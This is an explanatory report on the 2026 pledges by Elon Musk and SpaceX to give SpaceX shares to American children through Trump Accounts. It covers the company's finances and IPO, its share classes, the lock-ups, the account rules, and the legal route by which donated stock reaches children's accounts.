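# Elon Musk's Pledge of SpaceX Shares to American Children: Cost, Mechanics and Timeline

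## SpaceX stock and Trump Accounts

In the autumn of 2026 Elon Musk and SpaceX, the rocket company he founded and runs, promised to give shares in the company to tens of millions of American children. Musk pledged one share per child from his own holdings, and SpaceX then pledged another. The shares are to go into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for minors that the federal government launched that July. When Musk first made his promise, on 19 October, SpaceX shares had been publicly traded for about four months, and the accounts had been open for three and a half.

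### The company and its shares

A share is a slice of ownership in a company. Its owner can make money if the company pays out part of its profits as dividends or if the share's price rises. A share usually also carries a vote on company matters and a claim on whatever remains if the company closes down and pays its debts. Any gain from holding SpaceX stock would probably come mainly from a rise in its price. In its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), written for European buyers, SpaceX said it expected to keep any future earnings to pay for growth and did not anticipate paying cash dividends in the foreseeable future.

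SpaceX was founded in 2002. Its reusable Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy rockets carry satellites, cargo and astronauts, and it is the US government's main launch provider. In 2019 it began launching its own communication satellites, which provide broadband under the Starlink name, and by June 2026 it had about 9,600 in orbit. It gained its AI business on 2 February 2026 by merging with xAI, another of Musk's companies. The merger brought in the language model Grok, a very large data center called Colossus and the social network X, according to Morningstar's short company profile, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp*.

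Most of SpaceX's earnings come from Starlink, its satellite business, which earned about $7.2 billion in 2025 before interest, tax, depreciation, stock-based pay and a few other items. On the same generous measure, rockets earned about $0.7 billion and AI lost $1.2 billion. With the excluded costs included, the whole company lost $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025, and it lost another $4.3 billion in the first three months of 2026. These figures include xAI and X as if SpaceX had owned them all along. Fortune (2026) reported a smaller loss of $541 million for the second quarter, on revenue of $7.8 billion, up 92% from a year earlier.

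SpaceX also spends far more cash than its operations generate. In 2025, operations brought in $6.8 billion while investments used $19.6 billion, and outside funding covered the difference. A stock market listing is one way to raise more money.

### The listing of June 2026

On 11 June 2026, SpaceX priced its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, at $135 a share. It sold about 555.6 million shares and raised $75 billion, the most any company had ever raised in an IPO and more than double the $29.4 billion that the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in 2019, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026). Trading opened the next day at $150 on the Nasdaq stock exchange, under the symbol SPCX. The banks that managed the sale then exercised an option on another 83.3 million shares, which brought SpaceX's total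 to about $85.7 billion, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

The price has swung widely since. By 13 October it had been as high as $225.64 and as low as $104.83, according to Google Finance. Most of the fall had come by early August, when the stock stood at roughly half its June peak. It dropped further in after-hours trading on the evening SpaceX published its strong second-quarter results. *SpaceX Update* (2026), by the research firm PitchBook, had forecast swings of 20% to 30% on big news, partly because few of the company's shares were available to trade and partly because small investors had bought an unusually large part of the offering.

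What is the whole company worth? The usual measure is market value, the number of shares multiplied by the price of one. Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'*, gives both numbers. SpaceX had about 13.58 billion shares on 15 October, and the stock closed at $127.44 on 25 November, the day the company announced its part of the gift:

13.58 billion shares × $127.44 ≈ $1.73 trillion

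That is slightly below the $1.77 trillion at which Reuters (2026) put the company's value at the IPO price, which ranked it seventh among companies listed in the United States. It is also about 93 times SpaceX's 2025 revenue, or about 55 times its annualized second-quarter revenue. Investors at that price are paying mostly for businesses that do not exist yet, such as data centers in orbit, and analysts disagreed from the start about whether they should. MyJoyOnline's guide to the listing quoted one venture investor who saw many selling points in the number and range of SpaceX's projects, and an analyst at a trading firm who said the "numbers defy belief".

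### Class A and Class B

The 13.58 billion shares are of two kinds. About 8.25 billion are Class A shares, which trade on the Nasdaq and which the children are to receive from SpaceX. The other 5.33 billion are Class B shares, which do not trade. The two have the same claim on any dividend and on what remains if the company winds up. The holder of a Class B share can also swap it for one Class A share at any time, and this is why the market value above counts both kinds at the same price. (Counting Class A alone would give about $1.05 trillion and leave out most of what Musk owns.)

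Class A and Class B shares differ in voting power, with one vote per Class A share and ten per Class B share. Holders of the two classes vote together on most questions, but Class B holders alone choose a majority of the board. Right after the IPO, Class A made up 56% of the shares and had 11.5% of the votes.

Musk controls SpaceX because he holds more than nine-tenths of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of its prospectus filed with the US securities regulator on 3 June, put his share of the votes after the offering at about 82.4%. The European prospectus, two days later, gives 83.6%, but its own share counts work out at 82.4%, so the lower number looks right. A child with one Class A share would have one vote among more than 61 billion, in a company where Musk can already decide almost every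 question alone. Class B shares convert to Class A automatically on most transfers, so a new owner does not normally get the ten votes.

### What a lock-up is for

People who owned SpaceX stock before June 2026 could not all sell it as soon as trading began because of lock-ups, which are agreements that bar existing holders from selling or transferring their stock for a set time after a company lists. Companies and their banks use lock-ups because early investors and employees often hold far more stock than the IPO puts on the market, and many have waited years to sell. If they all sold in the first week, the price would probably collapse and the new buyers would lose money.

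That worry was real at SpaceX, where only 4.2% of shares could trade at first, by PitchBook's count. If owners had put a tenth of the remaining shares up for sale, the supply would have more than tripled. SpaceX therefore let those shares be sold in stages. Condon (2026) reported that the first release, in early August, would free more than 900 million shares and more than double the number available, with several more batches to follow over the following months. PitchBook thought these releases would affect the share price more than the company's earnings would for the first year and a half. Musk's own lock-up lasts until June 2027, so he cannot give his part of the gift before then.

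### Trump Accounts

Congress created Trump Accounts in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law that President Donald Trump signed on 4 July 2025. The White House now calls the law the Working Families Tax Cuts Act. The rules for the accounts are in section 530A of the tax code. Legally, a Trump Account is a type of traditional individual retirement account (IRA) with special rules that apply during childhood.

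The accounts went live and began accepting contributions on 4 July 2026. On the first trading day afterwards, Trump rang the opening bells of the New York Stock Exchange and the Nasdaq from the Oval Office. By then families had requested more than six million accounts, according to the White House's *President Trump Rings in Trump Accounts with Historic Opening Bell Ceremony*. The bank BNY and the brokerage Robinhood work with the Treasury to run the program, and parents manage the accounts through an app.

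A child is eligible for an account if they have a valid Social Security number and will still be under 18 at the end of the year the account opens. Family income does not affect eligibility. Parents can request an account, though by October 2026 the Treasury had opened most accounts without a request.

Trump Accounts can receive money from several sources. The best known is a one-time federal deposit of $1,000 for US citizens born from 1 January 2025 through 31 December 2028. The IRS, the federal tax agency, says parents must choose the deposit on Form 4547, even if the Treasury opened the account for them, although the White House has described the deposit as automatic. Older children can have accounts but do not get the $1,000.

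Parents, relatives, friends and employers can add up to $5,000 a year combined, a limit that will rise with the cost of living after 2027. Employers can contribute up to $2,500 of that. The federal $1,000 does not count towards the limit, nor do gifts that governments and charities make to a whole class of children at once, which the IRS calls qualified general contributions.

Trump Accounts offer decent but unspectacular tax treatment. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump Accounts* compares them with traditional IRAs, which have a higher contribution limit ($7,500 in 2026) but accept contributions only up to the owner's earnings from work. That rule excludes nearly all children, and it doesn't apply to Trump Accounts during childhood. But nobody can deduct those childhood contributions from the child's taxable income, while savers can often deduct contributions to a traditional IRA.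 Investment gains in a Trump Account aren't taxed until the money is withdrawn.

### The growth period and the index-fund rule

The special rules apply during what the law calls the growth period, which starts when a child's first Trump Account opens and ends on 31 December of the year the child turns 17. Almost no withdrawals are allowed during this period. PLANADVISER, a trade publication for retirement advisers, gives the main exceptions as a rollover, which moves the money to another account, and the child's death. After the growth period, the account follows the normal rules for a traditional IRA. A child born in March 2015, for example, can take money out from 1 January 2033, about two months before her eighteenth birthday.

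During the growth period the law also restricts what the account can hold. In the IRS's summary, an eligible investment is generally a mutual fund or exchange-traded fund that meets three conditions:

- It tracks an index made up mainly of US companies, such as the S&P 500, which covers about 500 of the largest.
- It does not use leverage, meaning that it does not borrow to enlarge its bets.
- Its yearly fees come to no more than 0.1% of the money in it, or $1 on every $1,000.

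An index that covers a single industry does not qualify, so even a low-cost fund of aerospace companies would be ineligible. Congress gave parents and the firms that run the accounts very little discretion. The Treasury and the IRS explain in proposed rules in the Federal Register that the written terms of every Trump Account must prohibit putting any of the money into anything except eligible investments before the growth period ends.

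A simple example shows the case for such a rule. If one company makes up 2% of an index fund and its stock falls by half, a child with $1,000 in the fund loses $10, while a child with $1,000 in that company alone loses $500. SpaceX stock did fall by about half between June and August 2026. A child can also have a small stake in SpaceX without a gift of stock, because funds that follow the biggest US firms can end up owning some of it alongside hundreds of other businesses.

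A SpaceX share does not meet the definition because it is not a fund, so a parent could not buy one with money in a Trump Account. Musk and SpaceX can plan to put tens of millions of single shares into these accounts only because the Treasury and the IRS made an exception for donated stock in September 2026, a month before Musk's promise.

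## What Musk and SpaceX promised, and when the shares are due

Musk made his pledge on 19 October 2026, a day after a rival AI company announced plans to use some of its own shares for the public good. Five weeks later SpaceX added a share of its own, and Musk then promised that more would follow in later years. As of 8 December, no shares had arrived. Changes in the wording of the promises affect which children get a share, who gives it and when.

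### The reply to Anthropic

The rival was Anthropic, whose Claude AI models compete with SpaceX's Grok. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), dated 18 October, set out a plan to commit 5% of the company's shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. The board could add another 2% for every 50% that the company's value rose above a set baseline.

Anthropic would own the fund outright and decide how to use it. Its early ideas included large donations to ordinary nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations", and it was thinking partly of workers who lose out as AI changes the labor market. *Musk pledges 2 SpaceX shares for every US child in America* (Rajan, 2026) valued Anthropic's commitment at around $54 billion in late November, about three times the value of the two SpaceX gifts combined.

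Musk replied on X to Anthropic's announcement: "I recommend giving the shares directly to the public." Anthropic had left room for direct payments, but a family that got money from its fund would not necessarily own any part of the company. Musk wanted people to have the stock itself. In another post that month, he called shares "stakes in the future economy" and wrote that giving them straight to people "is the way".

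On 19 October he turned the advice into an offer. "Next year," he wrote, "I will give one of my SpaceX shares to every kid in America." He added, "This will be the first of many." According to ABC News' *Musk pledges a share of his SpaceX company* (2026), an Associated Press report from that morning, Musk gave no further details of how he would do it.

The pledge was fairly definite about when the shares would be given and where they would come from. "Next year" meant 2027, and "one of my SpaceX shares" meant stock that Musk already owned, so SpaceX would not have to issue new shares. Musk did not say whether eligibility ended at 18, whether children had to be citizens or only residents, or how a young child would hold a share. "The first of many" could have meant more shares for the same children or other gifts.

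### How Trump Accounts came into it

Musk had not mentioned Trump Accounts. Trump first mentioned them later the same day, when he thanked Musk for giving stock to "millions of American children through TRUMP ACCOUNTS". SmokingJoe (2026), a Free Republic forum user, posted the full message there under its opening words, *A BIG THANK YOU to our legendary friend, @ElonMusk*. By evening, Zimmermann (2026) was treating the accounts as the stock's destination in *Trump thanks Elon Musk for pledging SpaceX stock to Trump Accounts*.

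Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also thanked Musk that evening. He wrote that children's accounts already held more than $8 billion in deposits, and that Musk's "extraordinary donation" would increase the total. The Treasury evidently understood the pledge as a gift to the accounts it oversees. Musk had still not said that the shares would go to those accounts, according to Inside the Suits' *One SpaceX share for every kid* (2026), a running log of the posts and filings about the pledge.

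Trump's message settled little beyond the use of Trump Accounts. EconoTimes' *Trump Says Musk's 2027 SpaceX Share Gift Will Use Trump Accounts* (2026) compares it with Musk's post and finds no age limit, citizenship test, residency test, transfer procedure or date within 2027 in either. Trump wrote "millions" of children where Musk had written "every kid". That may only be loose phrasing, but it turned out to be closer to what SpaceX promised in November.

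The route was a natural guess because another SpaceX executive had already chosen it. In July, Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president and chief operating officer, and her husband Robert had pledged one share to each of more than 2 million children with Trump Accounts, from their own holdings. Lin reports that their first distribution, set for December, is for children aged 11 to 17 in lower-income areas. The Shotwells' gift is separate from Musk's and the company's, so a child who qualified for all three could have three SpaceX shares by the summer of 2027.

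Both announcements came at a difficult time for the AI industry and for Musk. In a poll that ABC News reported alongside the October pledge, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Musk was also the biggest known donor in the midterm elections and had spent more than $276 million since July to help Republicans keep Congress. They lost it in early November, and Rajan counts opponents of data centers among the Democrats' biggest winners. Three weeks later, SpaceX announced its part of the giveaway, hours after federal regulators approved its plan for a million data-center satellites. Rao (2026), in *Musk pledges SpaceX share giveaway to every US child*, described the October pledge as the latest effort by AI leaders to win over a skeptical public. One fund manager told Reuters in November that the giveaway was probably publicity for Trump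 Accounts and a counter to Anthropic's philanthropy. These are outsiders' guesses about motive, though the timing makes them plausible.

### November: a share from the company

On the evening of Wednesday 25 November, SpaceX (2026) published a release on its investor website, *SpaceX to Invest in the Next Generation of Americans*. The company promised to create new Class A shares and give one to "every currently active Trump Account". It said Musk "will personally match the number of shares donated by SpaceX" as part of his October pledge.

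SpaceX gave no delivery date. The dates come from two posts that Musk wrote that night. At 10:43 p.m. New York time he wrote that "Every child in America" would get two shares, the first from SpaceX and the second from his own holdings. A little over two hours later he added that SpaceX would transfer its share the following month, and that his own would follow "when my lockup expires in June next year". The company share was therefore due in December 2026 and Musk's share in June 2027. (His lock-up ends on 12 June, according to the prospectus that Inside the Suits checked.)

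In November, Musk repeated his October promise to give each child one share from his own holdings in 2027. SpaceX added a second share, which the company's other owners help to pay for. Several reports nevertheless described the news as Musk doubling his gift. Berkowitz (2026), in *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*, said that Musk had pledged both shares and doubled his October offer, and the full headline of CBS News' *Elon Musk and SpaceX pledge two shares per U.S. child* (2026) ends with the words "doubling his commitment".

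After the November release, a child with an active account could expect one share in 2026 and another in 2027, instead of only one in 2027.

### "Every kid" and "every currently active Trump Account"

The November wording may be worse than the October wording for a child without an active account. "Every kid in America" covers about 72 million people under 18, with or without an account. SpaceX's promise excludes any child whose account is not active, and the company had not defined "active" at the time. Musk's post that night still promised two shares to every child, which cannot be right if SpaceX gives its share only to children with active accounts.

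Musk's promise to match "the number of shares donated by SpaceX" sets how many shares he will give, but not which children will get them. Suppose, for illustration, that SpaceX gives out 20 million shares in December and that 30 million accounts are active by the following June. A literal match would require Musk to give 20 million shares, leaving 10 million active accounts without one unless he chose to give more. The October pledge, taken literally, would require about 72 million shares.

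The match may replace the October pledge and narrow it, or it may be a first installment, with Musk still intending to reach the remaining children somehow. SpaceX's phrase "as part of his pledge" allows for either. Inside the Suits takes the narrower view and now measures the promise against the number of active accounts instead of the census count of children it first used. The narrower view seems the safer assumption for a family, because neither Musk nor SpaceX has described any way for a child without a Trump Account to receive a share.

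Even the link between Musk's donations and Trump Accounts has less support than one might expect. SpaceX did not respond when Reuters asked whether the two would be linked, according to Rajan. Musk came closest to confirming it on 6 December, when he discussed the shares and told parents to claim their children's accounts in the same post.

The word "currently" is a smaller problem. Read strictly, it limits the company's gift to accounts that were active on 25 November, so a parent who acted the next day would be too late. That would make Musk's advice to parents on 6 December odd, since following it could no longer help them get the share. SpaceX will more probably take its list of accounts later, but Faisal (2026), in *Musk Says First Free SpaceX Shares Could Reach Children's Trump Accounts*, found that the company had set no cutoff date as of 8 December.

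### A share every year

On Thanksgiving Day, 26 November, Musk wrote that he would be donating "another share of SpaceX to all kids in America every year". The phrase "the first of many" from October now seemed to mean repeated gifts of the same kind.

It is also the vaguest of the promises. Lin reports that neither Musk nor SpaceX had explained how an annual gift would work. Musk gave no start or end year and did not mention accounts. His word "another" suggests a share on top of the two he had promised the night before, but it is unclear whether the yearly shares begin in 2027, alongside his June share, or in 2028. If he keeps the promise and gives one share a year until each child turns 18, a child born in January 2028 would receive about 18 shares, while a 16-year-old might receive one or two.

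Less than a day after SpaceX limited its own gift to active accounts, Musk again wrote about "all kids in America". He seems to use the phrase loosely, so any one of his posts is weak evidence of exactly who would receive shares.

### How firm the promises are

Musk and SpaceX have both said publicly that they will give the shares, but neither has published a signed agreement that obliges them to. Under American contract law, a promise of a gift is usually unenforceable because the recipient gives nothing in return. There are exceptions, such as when someone has reasonably relied on a promise and lost out as a result, but a parent would struggle to show much of a loss from not receiving a share.

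SpaceX called its promise "a commitment" at the top of the release, but in the legal notice lower down it described the same promise as "intended future contributions" of stock. It warned there that such plans involve risks, many of them outside its control, and gave "third-party and government approvals" as its one example. SpaceX also told readers not to rely unduly on its statements about the future, and it accepted no duty to update them unless the law required it.

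Most of this is routine. American companies attach a similar notice to almost any announcement about their plans, since it gives them some protection if investors later sue over a failed forecast. It isn't evidence that SpaceX expects to back out. The example about approvals is more informative, because SpaceX chose it for a release about the pledge alone. The company did not name the approvals it needs, but it cannot put shares into children's accounts by itself. As EconoTimes explains, the Treasury's rules provide for stock gifts through eligible governments or charities.

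Approval inside SpaceX looks like much less of an obstacle, since Musk controls most of the votes. He already has far more shares than his own gift requires, so once his lock-up ends, that gift depends mainly on whether he still wants to make it.

Outsiders will be able to check whether he does. Musk runs SpaceX and chairs its board, so he must report any gift of its shares to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 4. Inside the Suits notes that he has two business days to do so. If SpaceX issues new stock instead, it doesn't file a Form 4, but a large issue would show up in the share count in its quarterly reports. The Treasury also publishes figures on deposits. Parents can check more easily by looking at the account in the app.

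When SpaceX announced its share of the gift in November, it had filed nothing with the SEC about the plan. The public knew about the gift from Musk's posts and a release of three short paragraphs plus the legal notice.

### Waiting for the first shares

On Sunday 6 December Brad Gerstner, chief executive of the investment firm Altimeter Capital, posted that parents had claimed 3 million Trump Accounts in seven days. Musk replied that he was hoping "to be able to distribute the first SpaceX shares" in "a week or so". He repeated that his personal share would come as soon as his lock-up expired in June. *Elon Musk promises free SpaceX shares for children through Trump Accounts* (The News International, 2026) also quotes Musk's post, along with his advice to parents: "Be sure to claim your child's account!"

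A week from that Sunday was 13 December, and "or so" allows for a few more days. Musk was expressing a hope, though some of the coverage made it sound firmer. CBS News' *SpaceX shares could reach kids' Trump Accounts in about a week* (2026) has a cautious headline but opens by reporting that Musk said the shares "will hit" the accounts in about that time. Musk gave a clearer deadline in November, when he said SpaceX would transfer its shares in December. The company will have missed it if the shares have not moved by the end of the month.

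"The first SpaceX shares" is also ambiguous. Musk may have meant the first of each child's two shares, since he then mentioned the second, or he may have meant a first batch, with other accounts to follow. If SpaceX delivers the shares in batches, an empty account in mid-December would not mean that a child had missed out.

A separate lock-up on other owners' shares was due to expire on Tuesday 8 December, two days after the post. It covered up to 797.6 million shares, by Faisal's count, and its expiry did not allow Musk to give away his own.

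On 8 December Faisal was still describing the company's shares as something to come, possibly before Christmas. The promises then stood as follows:

| Promise | Giver | Due | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One newly issued share for every "currently active" Trump Account | SpaceX | December 2026, according to Musk | Not yet delivered; Musk hoped to start by about 13 December |
| One existing share for "every kid in America", later described as a match for SpaceX's number | Musk | June 2027, after his lock-up ends | Not yet due |
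| Another share for "all kids in America every year" | Musk | No starting date given | No plan published |
| One existing share for each of more than 2 million children | Gwynne and Robert Shotwell | First distribution in December 2026 | Scheduled |

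## How a donated share gets into a child's account

Under the current rules, only a charity or a government can give stock to a child's Trump Account, so a company like SpaceX or a billionaire like Elon Musk has to give the shares to one of those first. The charity then tells the Treasury which group of children should receive them. If the Treasury approves, the shares go to the financial firm that holds the accounts, and each child in the group gets the same number of shares.

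Congress created this route in 2025 for gifts to large groups of children. The Treasury opened it to stock through an announcement in July 2026 and regulations in September.

### The law on gifts to a whole class of children

A donor who wants to reach millions of children needs the qualified general contribution, which does not count towards the $5,000 yearly limit, as the IRS confirmed in Notice 2025-68, its guidance of December 2025. Section 530A lets certain donors name a class of children and hand over one sum, which the Treasury divides equally:

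gift per child = total gift ÷ number of children in the class

If a state gave $50 million for a class of 500,000 children, each account would receive $100.

The permitted donors are states, tribal governments, some other public bodies and charities, but not individuals or companies. Musk could make ordinary contributions as an individual, but only to one child at a time, and each would count toward the $5,000 that the child's family and friends can add that year. SpaceX could contribute as an employer, but only for its own workers and their children. To reach children across the country, either would have to give through a charity. This can be a private foundation that the donor controls. According to the Council on Foundations' *Trump Accounts Explainer*, it can also be the sponsor of a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants.

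Donors get little freedom to choose the children. The law offers three kinds of class:

- every child under 18 with an account
- every such child living in one or more approved areas, such as a state
- every such child born in particular calendar years

The September regulations added an "approved class", which combines a place with a year of birth and must contain at least 5,000 children. A donor could choose twelve-year-olds in Ohio, but not the children of teachers or children whose own parents earn below a certain amount.

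Donors who want to help poorer families have to select poorer places instead. The Treasury and the IRS have proposed letting them define an area by five-digit ZIP codes, again with at least 5,000 eligible children. The ZIP codes would have to either form one continuous area without holes or all have median household incomes below a set threshold. The public had until 30 November to comment.

SpaceX pledged a share to every "currently active" account, but none of the permitted classes of recipients depends on whether an account is active. A nationwide gift goes to every child under 18 who has an account, and the Council on Foundations notes that accounts the Treasury opened automatically can receive such gifts before a parent does anything. Either SpaceX means "active" to include all these accounts, or the Treasury will have to allow a narrower class than the published ones.

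### How the Treasury opened the route to stock

The U.S. Treasury announced on 2 July 2026, two days before the accounts opened, that it would accept large gifts of "readily tradable public company stock". According to the department's *Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts* (2026), "eligible philanthropic contributors" would transfer approved stock to the Treasury, and the stock would then go to eligible children in line with the donor's instructions, the law and Treasury guidance.

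Reuters reported that day that individuals and corporations would be able to donate, which suggested that SpaceX itself could give its shares to the Treasury (Bogage, 2026). The announcement did not spell out the conditions for donating, and it had little legal weight. Western CPE, a company that trains accountants, contrasted it with the published guidance that its readers could rely on.

The Treasury and the IRS issued the missing rules on 30 September as temporary regulations (Federal Register document 2026-20026). Lake (2026), in *Gwynne Shotwell's $300 million SpaceX pledge to Trump Accounts*, explains that only governments, tribal governments and charities can contribute stock to the accounts, and that the Treasury must approve each gift. Individuals and corporations can therefore supply the stock but cannot contribute it themselves. A charity's contribution counts as a qualified general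 contribution, and the $5,000 limit does not apply to it.

The same regulations let the Treasury open accounts for children whose families had not asked for one. *Treasury offers auto enrollment for Trump Accounts* (Cohn, 2026) describes this as a way for philanthropic gifts to reach millions of children. This matters for a giveaway of this size because a donor can only give to accounts that exist. About seven million accounts were open a month after the July launch. By 1 October, Lake reports, the Treasury had opened one for nearly every eligible child, or about 60 million. Parents still have to act before an employer can contribute, according to *Treasury sets auto-enrollment rules for Trump Accounts* (Almazora, 2026).

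Temporary regulations take effect at once, but federal law makes them expire within three years. These will expire by the end of September 2029 unless the Treasury replaces them with final ones. The Treasury may also change them before then in response to comments. A share that arrives in December 2026 could still be under the holding rule, described below, for two years after the September 2029 deadline.

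### One share from SpaceX to a child

The shares SpaceX itself is donating do not exist yet, so its board has to authorize them. They will be Class A, the kind the Treasury can accept. The timing may partly reflect the lock-up that was due to end on 8 December, which lasts 180 days according to The News International. Banks that run an IPO usually make the company promise not to issue much new stock during the same period. If SpaceX made that promise, early December was the first time it could easily issue tens of millions of shares.

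The shares Musk would donate already exist, but his lock-up restricts them until June 2027. He owned about 6.42 billion SpaceX shares in June 2026, more than the total number of Class B shares, so hundreds of millions of his shares are apparently already Class A. He would not need to convert any of his Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, to keep his pledge.

Next, a charity has to take the shares and agree to pass them on. Reports of the gift tend to skip this stage. For example, *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes SpaceX as contributing to the accounts, with Musk matching the donation. The charity's board could refuse, though that seems very unlikely if the donor controls the charity. The regulations also remove some of the usual obstacles by treating a contribution to Trump Accounts as serving a charity's purposes,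 and by treating a private foundation as having met the rules that normally require it to monitor how its grants are spent.

The Treasury's review is the most important step. The Treasury has to approve the stock, which must be publicly traded, and accept the class of children. It also needs to know how many children are in the class. It can divide almost any sum of cash among almost any number of accounts, but giving each child exactly one share requires as many shares as children. If SpaceX delivered 60 million shares and the class contained 60.2 million children, the company would have to find another 200,000 shares or the Treasury would have to give out fractions. The outside approvals that SpaceX mentioned in its November release are probably those of the charity and the Treasury.

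After approval, the stock moves from the Treasury to the trustee, the institution that legally holds each account for the child and that, according to PLANADVISER, the Treasury chooses. The trustee can probably receive the shares in one block and credit the accounts in its own records, which would avoid 60 million separate stock transfers. This stage could fail for a child who has no account, perhaps because the child was born recently or has no Social Security number. The Treasury plans to enroll eligible children periodically, which should include newborns.

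*Musk's SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts' stock rules to the test* (Almazora, 2026) reports that parents cannot turn down donated stock at this last stage. Each account's "responsible party", usually a parent, can choose among the available index funds or move the account to another trustee. Carolyn Schenck, a tax lawyer who used to work at the IRS, told CNBC that the recipient organization or trustee normally has the final say over a charitable gift, but here it is "the donor that's dictating the terms of the gift".

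It is also unclear how the ban on refusing fits with state law, which generally lets people refuse property offered to them. Few parents are likely to go to court over one share worth a little over $100.

### Why the index-fund rule does not block the gift

The index-fund rule limits families to a few funds, initially five from BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. Congress wrote no exception to the rule for donated shares.

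The Treasury avoids this problem by reading the restriction as a rule about how an account invests its money. A trustee who used $127 from a child's account to buy a SpaceX share would be investing account funds in a forbidden asset, but a donor who gives the share uses no account funds.

This reading of the words is reasonable but fairly convenient. An account that holds only one donated share is invested entirely in a single company, which the index-fund rule seems designed to prevent. The regulations also require the account to keep the share, potentially for years. Jane Ditelberg, chief tax strategist at the bank Northern Trust, told CNBC that a court could regard a requirement to hold individual stock as an investment decision. She would not predict the result but thought there was "room for a challenge".

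The Treasury would have a harder time defending its reading now than a few years ago. Until 2024, courts usually deferred to a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law, a doctrine called Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine that year, so a judge would now decide independently what Congress meant. But a challenger would first have to show that the rule had caused them some harm, which is hard for someone who has just received a free share. The legal doubt looks real but is unlikely to stop the December delivery.

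### The five-year holding rule

The trustee generally cannot sell donated stock until five years have passed or the growth period has ended, whichever comes first. Since the growth period ends in the year the child turns 17, older children wait less. If the company share arrives in mid-December 2026 and Musk's share in mid-June 2027, the rule works out like this:

| Child's year of birth | Holding period ends for the company share | Holding period ends for Musk's share |
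|---|---|---|
| 2011 | End of 2028 | End of 2028 |
| 2014 | Mid-December 2031 | End of 2031 |
| 2020 | Mid-December 2031 | Mid-June 2032 |

After the holding period, the shares of the child born in 2020 could be sold, but the proceeds would have to stay in the account, in an index fund, until the growth period ended in 2037.

The trustee can sell the shares early only in certain corporate transactions or if a national stock exchange delists the company. If SpaceX lost half its value again but stayed on the Nasdaq, every child would have to keep the stock. A trustee that sells too soon must buy back the same number of shares of the same class, so it has a strong reason to block early sales.

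The Treasury and the IRS wrote in the regulations that donors hope the five-year wait will make families feel they have "a stake in the fate of the corporation". That is close to Musk's own argument for giving people shares. Ditelberg gave a more practical reason for the wait, that it protects donors from a wave of selling. A founder who gives away tens of millions of shares usually keeps many more, and would lose money if the recipients all sold at once and pushed the price down. She thought the rule would make founders more willing to give.

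Adam Michel, who directs tax policy studies at the libertarian Cato Institute, objected that families can neither choose the asset nor sell it. He would have welcomed letting parents choose from more investments. His criticism seems fair, since the holding rule does more for the donor than for the child. The best defense of the rule is probably that some donors would give nothing without it, and children are better off with a share they can't sell than with none.

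### The Dell and Shotwell gifts

Two earlier donors had already planned gifts to millions of accounts. Michael Dell, the founder of the computer company Dell, and his wife Susan pledged $6.25 billion in December 2025. They chose cash:

25 million children × $250 = $6.25 billion

The money is for children aged 10 and under who live in areas with a median household income below $150,000. A family's own income doesn't count, so the money can go to rich families in modest neighborhoods but not to poor families in expensive ones. The Treasury therefore needs only a child's age and address, and parents don't have to prove what they earn.

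The Dell gift is a good precedent for the scale of Musk and SpaceX's plan, but it tests only part of the process because it is in cash. Cash needs no exception to the index-fund rule and no holding period. The Treasury can split it to the cent, and the trustee can put it straight into a fund.

Gwynne and Robert Shotwell's gift of one SpaceX share each to more than two million children is much smaller and a closer match. It covers ages 11 to 17, starting where the Dells' age range stops, and emphasizes places near the couple's home in central Texas. They promised the gift before the Treasury had finished the rules for stock, and the "approved class" that combines age with place looks well suited to a gift like theirs.

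Their pledge also shows that donated stock can change in value while the paperwork is being completed. Trump valued the pledge at $325 million in July, and Lake calculated about $330 million in early October. At the closing price on 25 November, two million shares were worth about $255 million. Each child is still due one share, but that share is now worth less, whereas the Dells' gift will still be $250 when it arrives.

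The first Shotwell shares are also due in December. If they reach the accounts before SpaceX's, they will show that a SpaceX share can pass through a charity, the Treasury and the trustee. SpaceX would then have to repeat the process for perhaps thirty times as many children.

### Custodial accounts and direct registration

People gave stock to children long before Trump Accounts existed. The usual way is a custodial brokerage account, in which an adult manages investments that legally belong to the child. A less common way is direct registration, which doesn't use a broker. Instead, a transfer agent, the firm that keeps the company's list of shareholders, records the owner's name on that list. Rios (2026) noted in *Elon Musk Wants to Give Every Kid in America a SpaceX Share* that the choice also determines the child's later taxes.

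| Route | Paperwork | Control of the share | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump Account | None from the family for a gift to a class of children, once the Treasury has opened the account | The trustee holds it and generally cannot sell until the holding period ends | About 60 million children by October 2026 |
| Custodial brokerage account | An adult applies for each child, and the broker checks the adult's identity | The adult can sell at any time for the child's benefit; the child takes over at 18 or 21 in most states | Families who open an account |
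| Direct registration | The transfer agent needs each child's name, address and tax number, and usually an adult custodian | Usually the adult custodian, until the child comes of age | Families who send in their details |

For a grandparent with one grandchild, a custodial account is probably better than a Trump Account. It can hold any stock, has no five-year wait, and can pay for things the child needs before 18. But custodial accounts are hard to use for a gift to every American child. SpaceX has no list of these children, and even with one it could not open the accounts itself, because a willing adult must apply for each. Even if the form took only ten minutes, 60 million of them would take ten million hours. Many parents would never fill one in for a single share, probably including many of the poorest, who are least likely to have a broker already.

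A donor would also lose control of the shares after giving them away. Custodians could sell immediately, and with tens of millions of shares, some surely would. SpaceX could try to attach conditions through a trust, but that would require more documents and someone to enforce the conditions.

Direct registration removes the broker and comes closest to what Musk described when he recommended giving shares "directly to the public". It still involves an adult, because minors can generally cancel contracts they make, so transfer agents prefer to register a child's stock in a custodian's name. SpaceX would also have tens of millions more registered shareholders, each entitled to notices of meetings. Even at $1 per child a year, keeping records and sending notices for shares that pay no dividend would cost $60 million a year for 60 million children.

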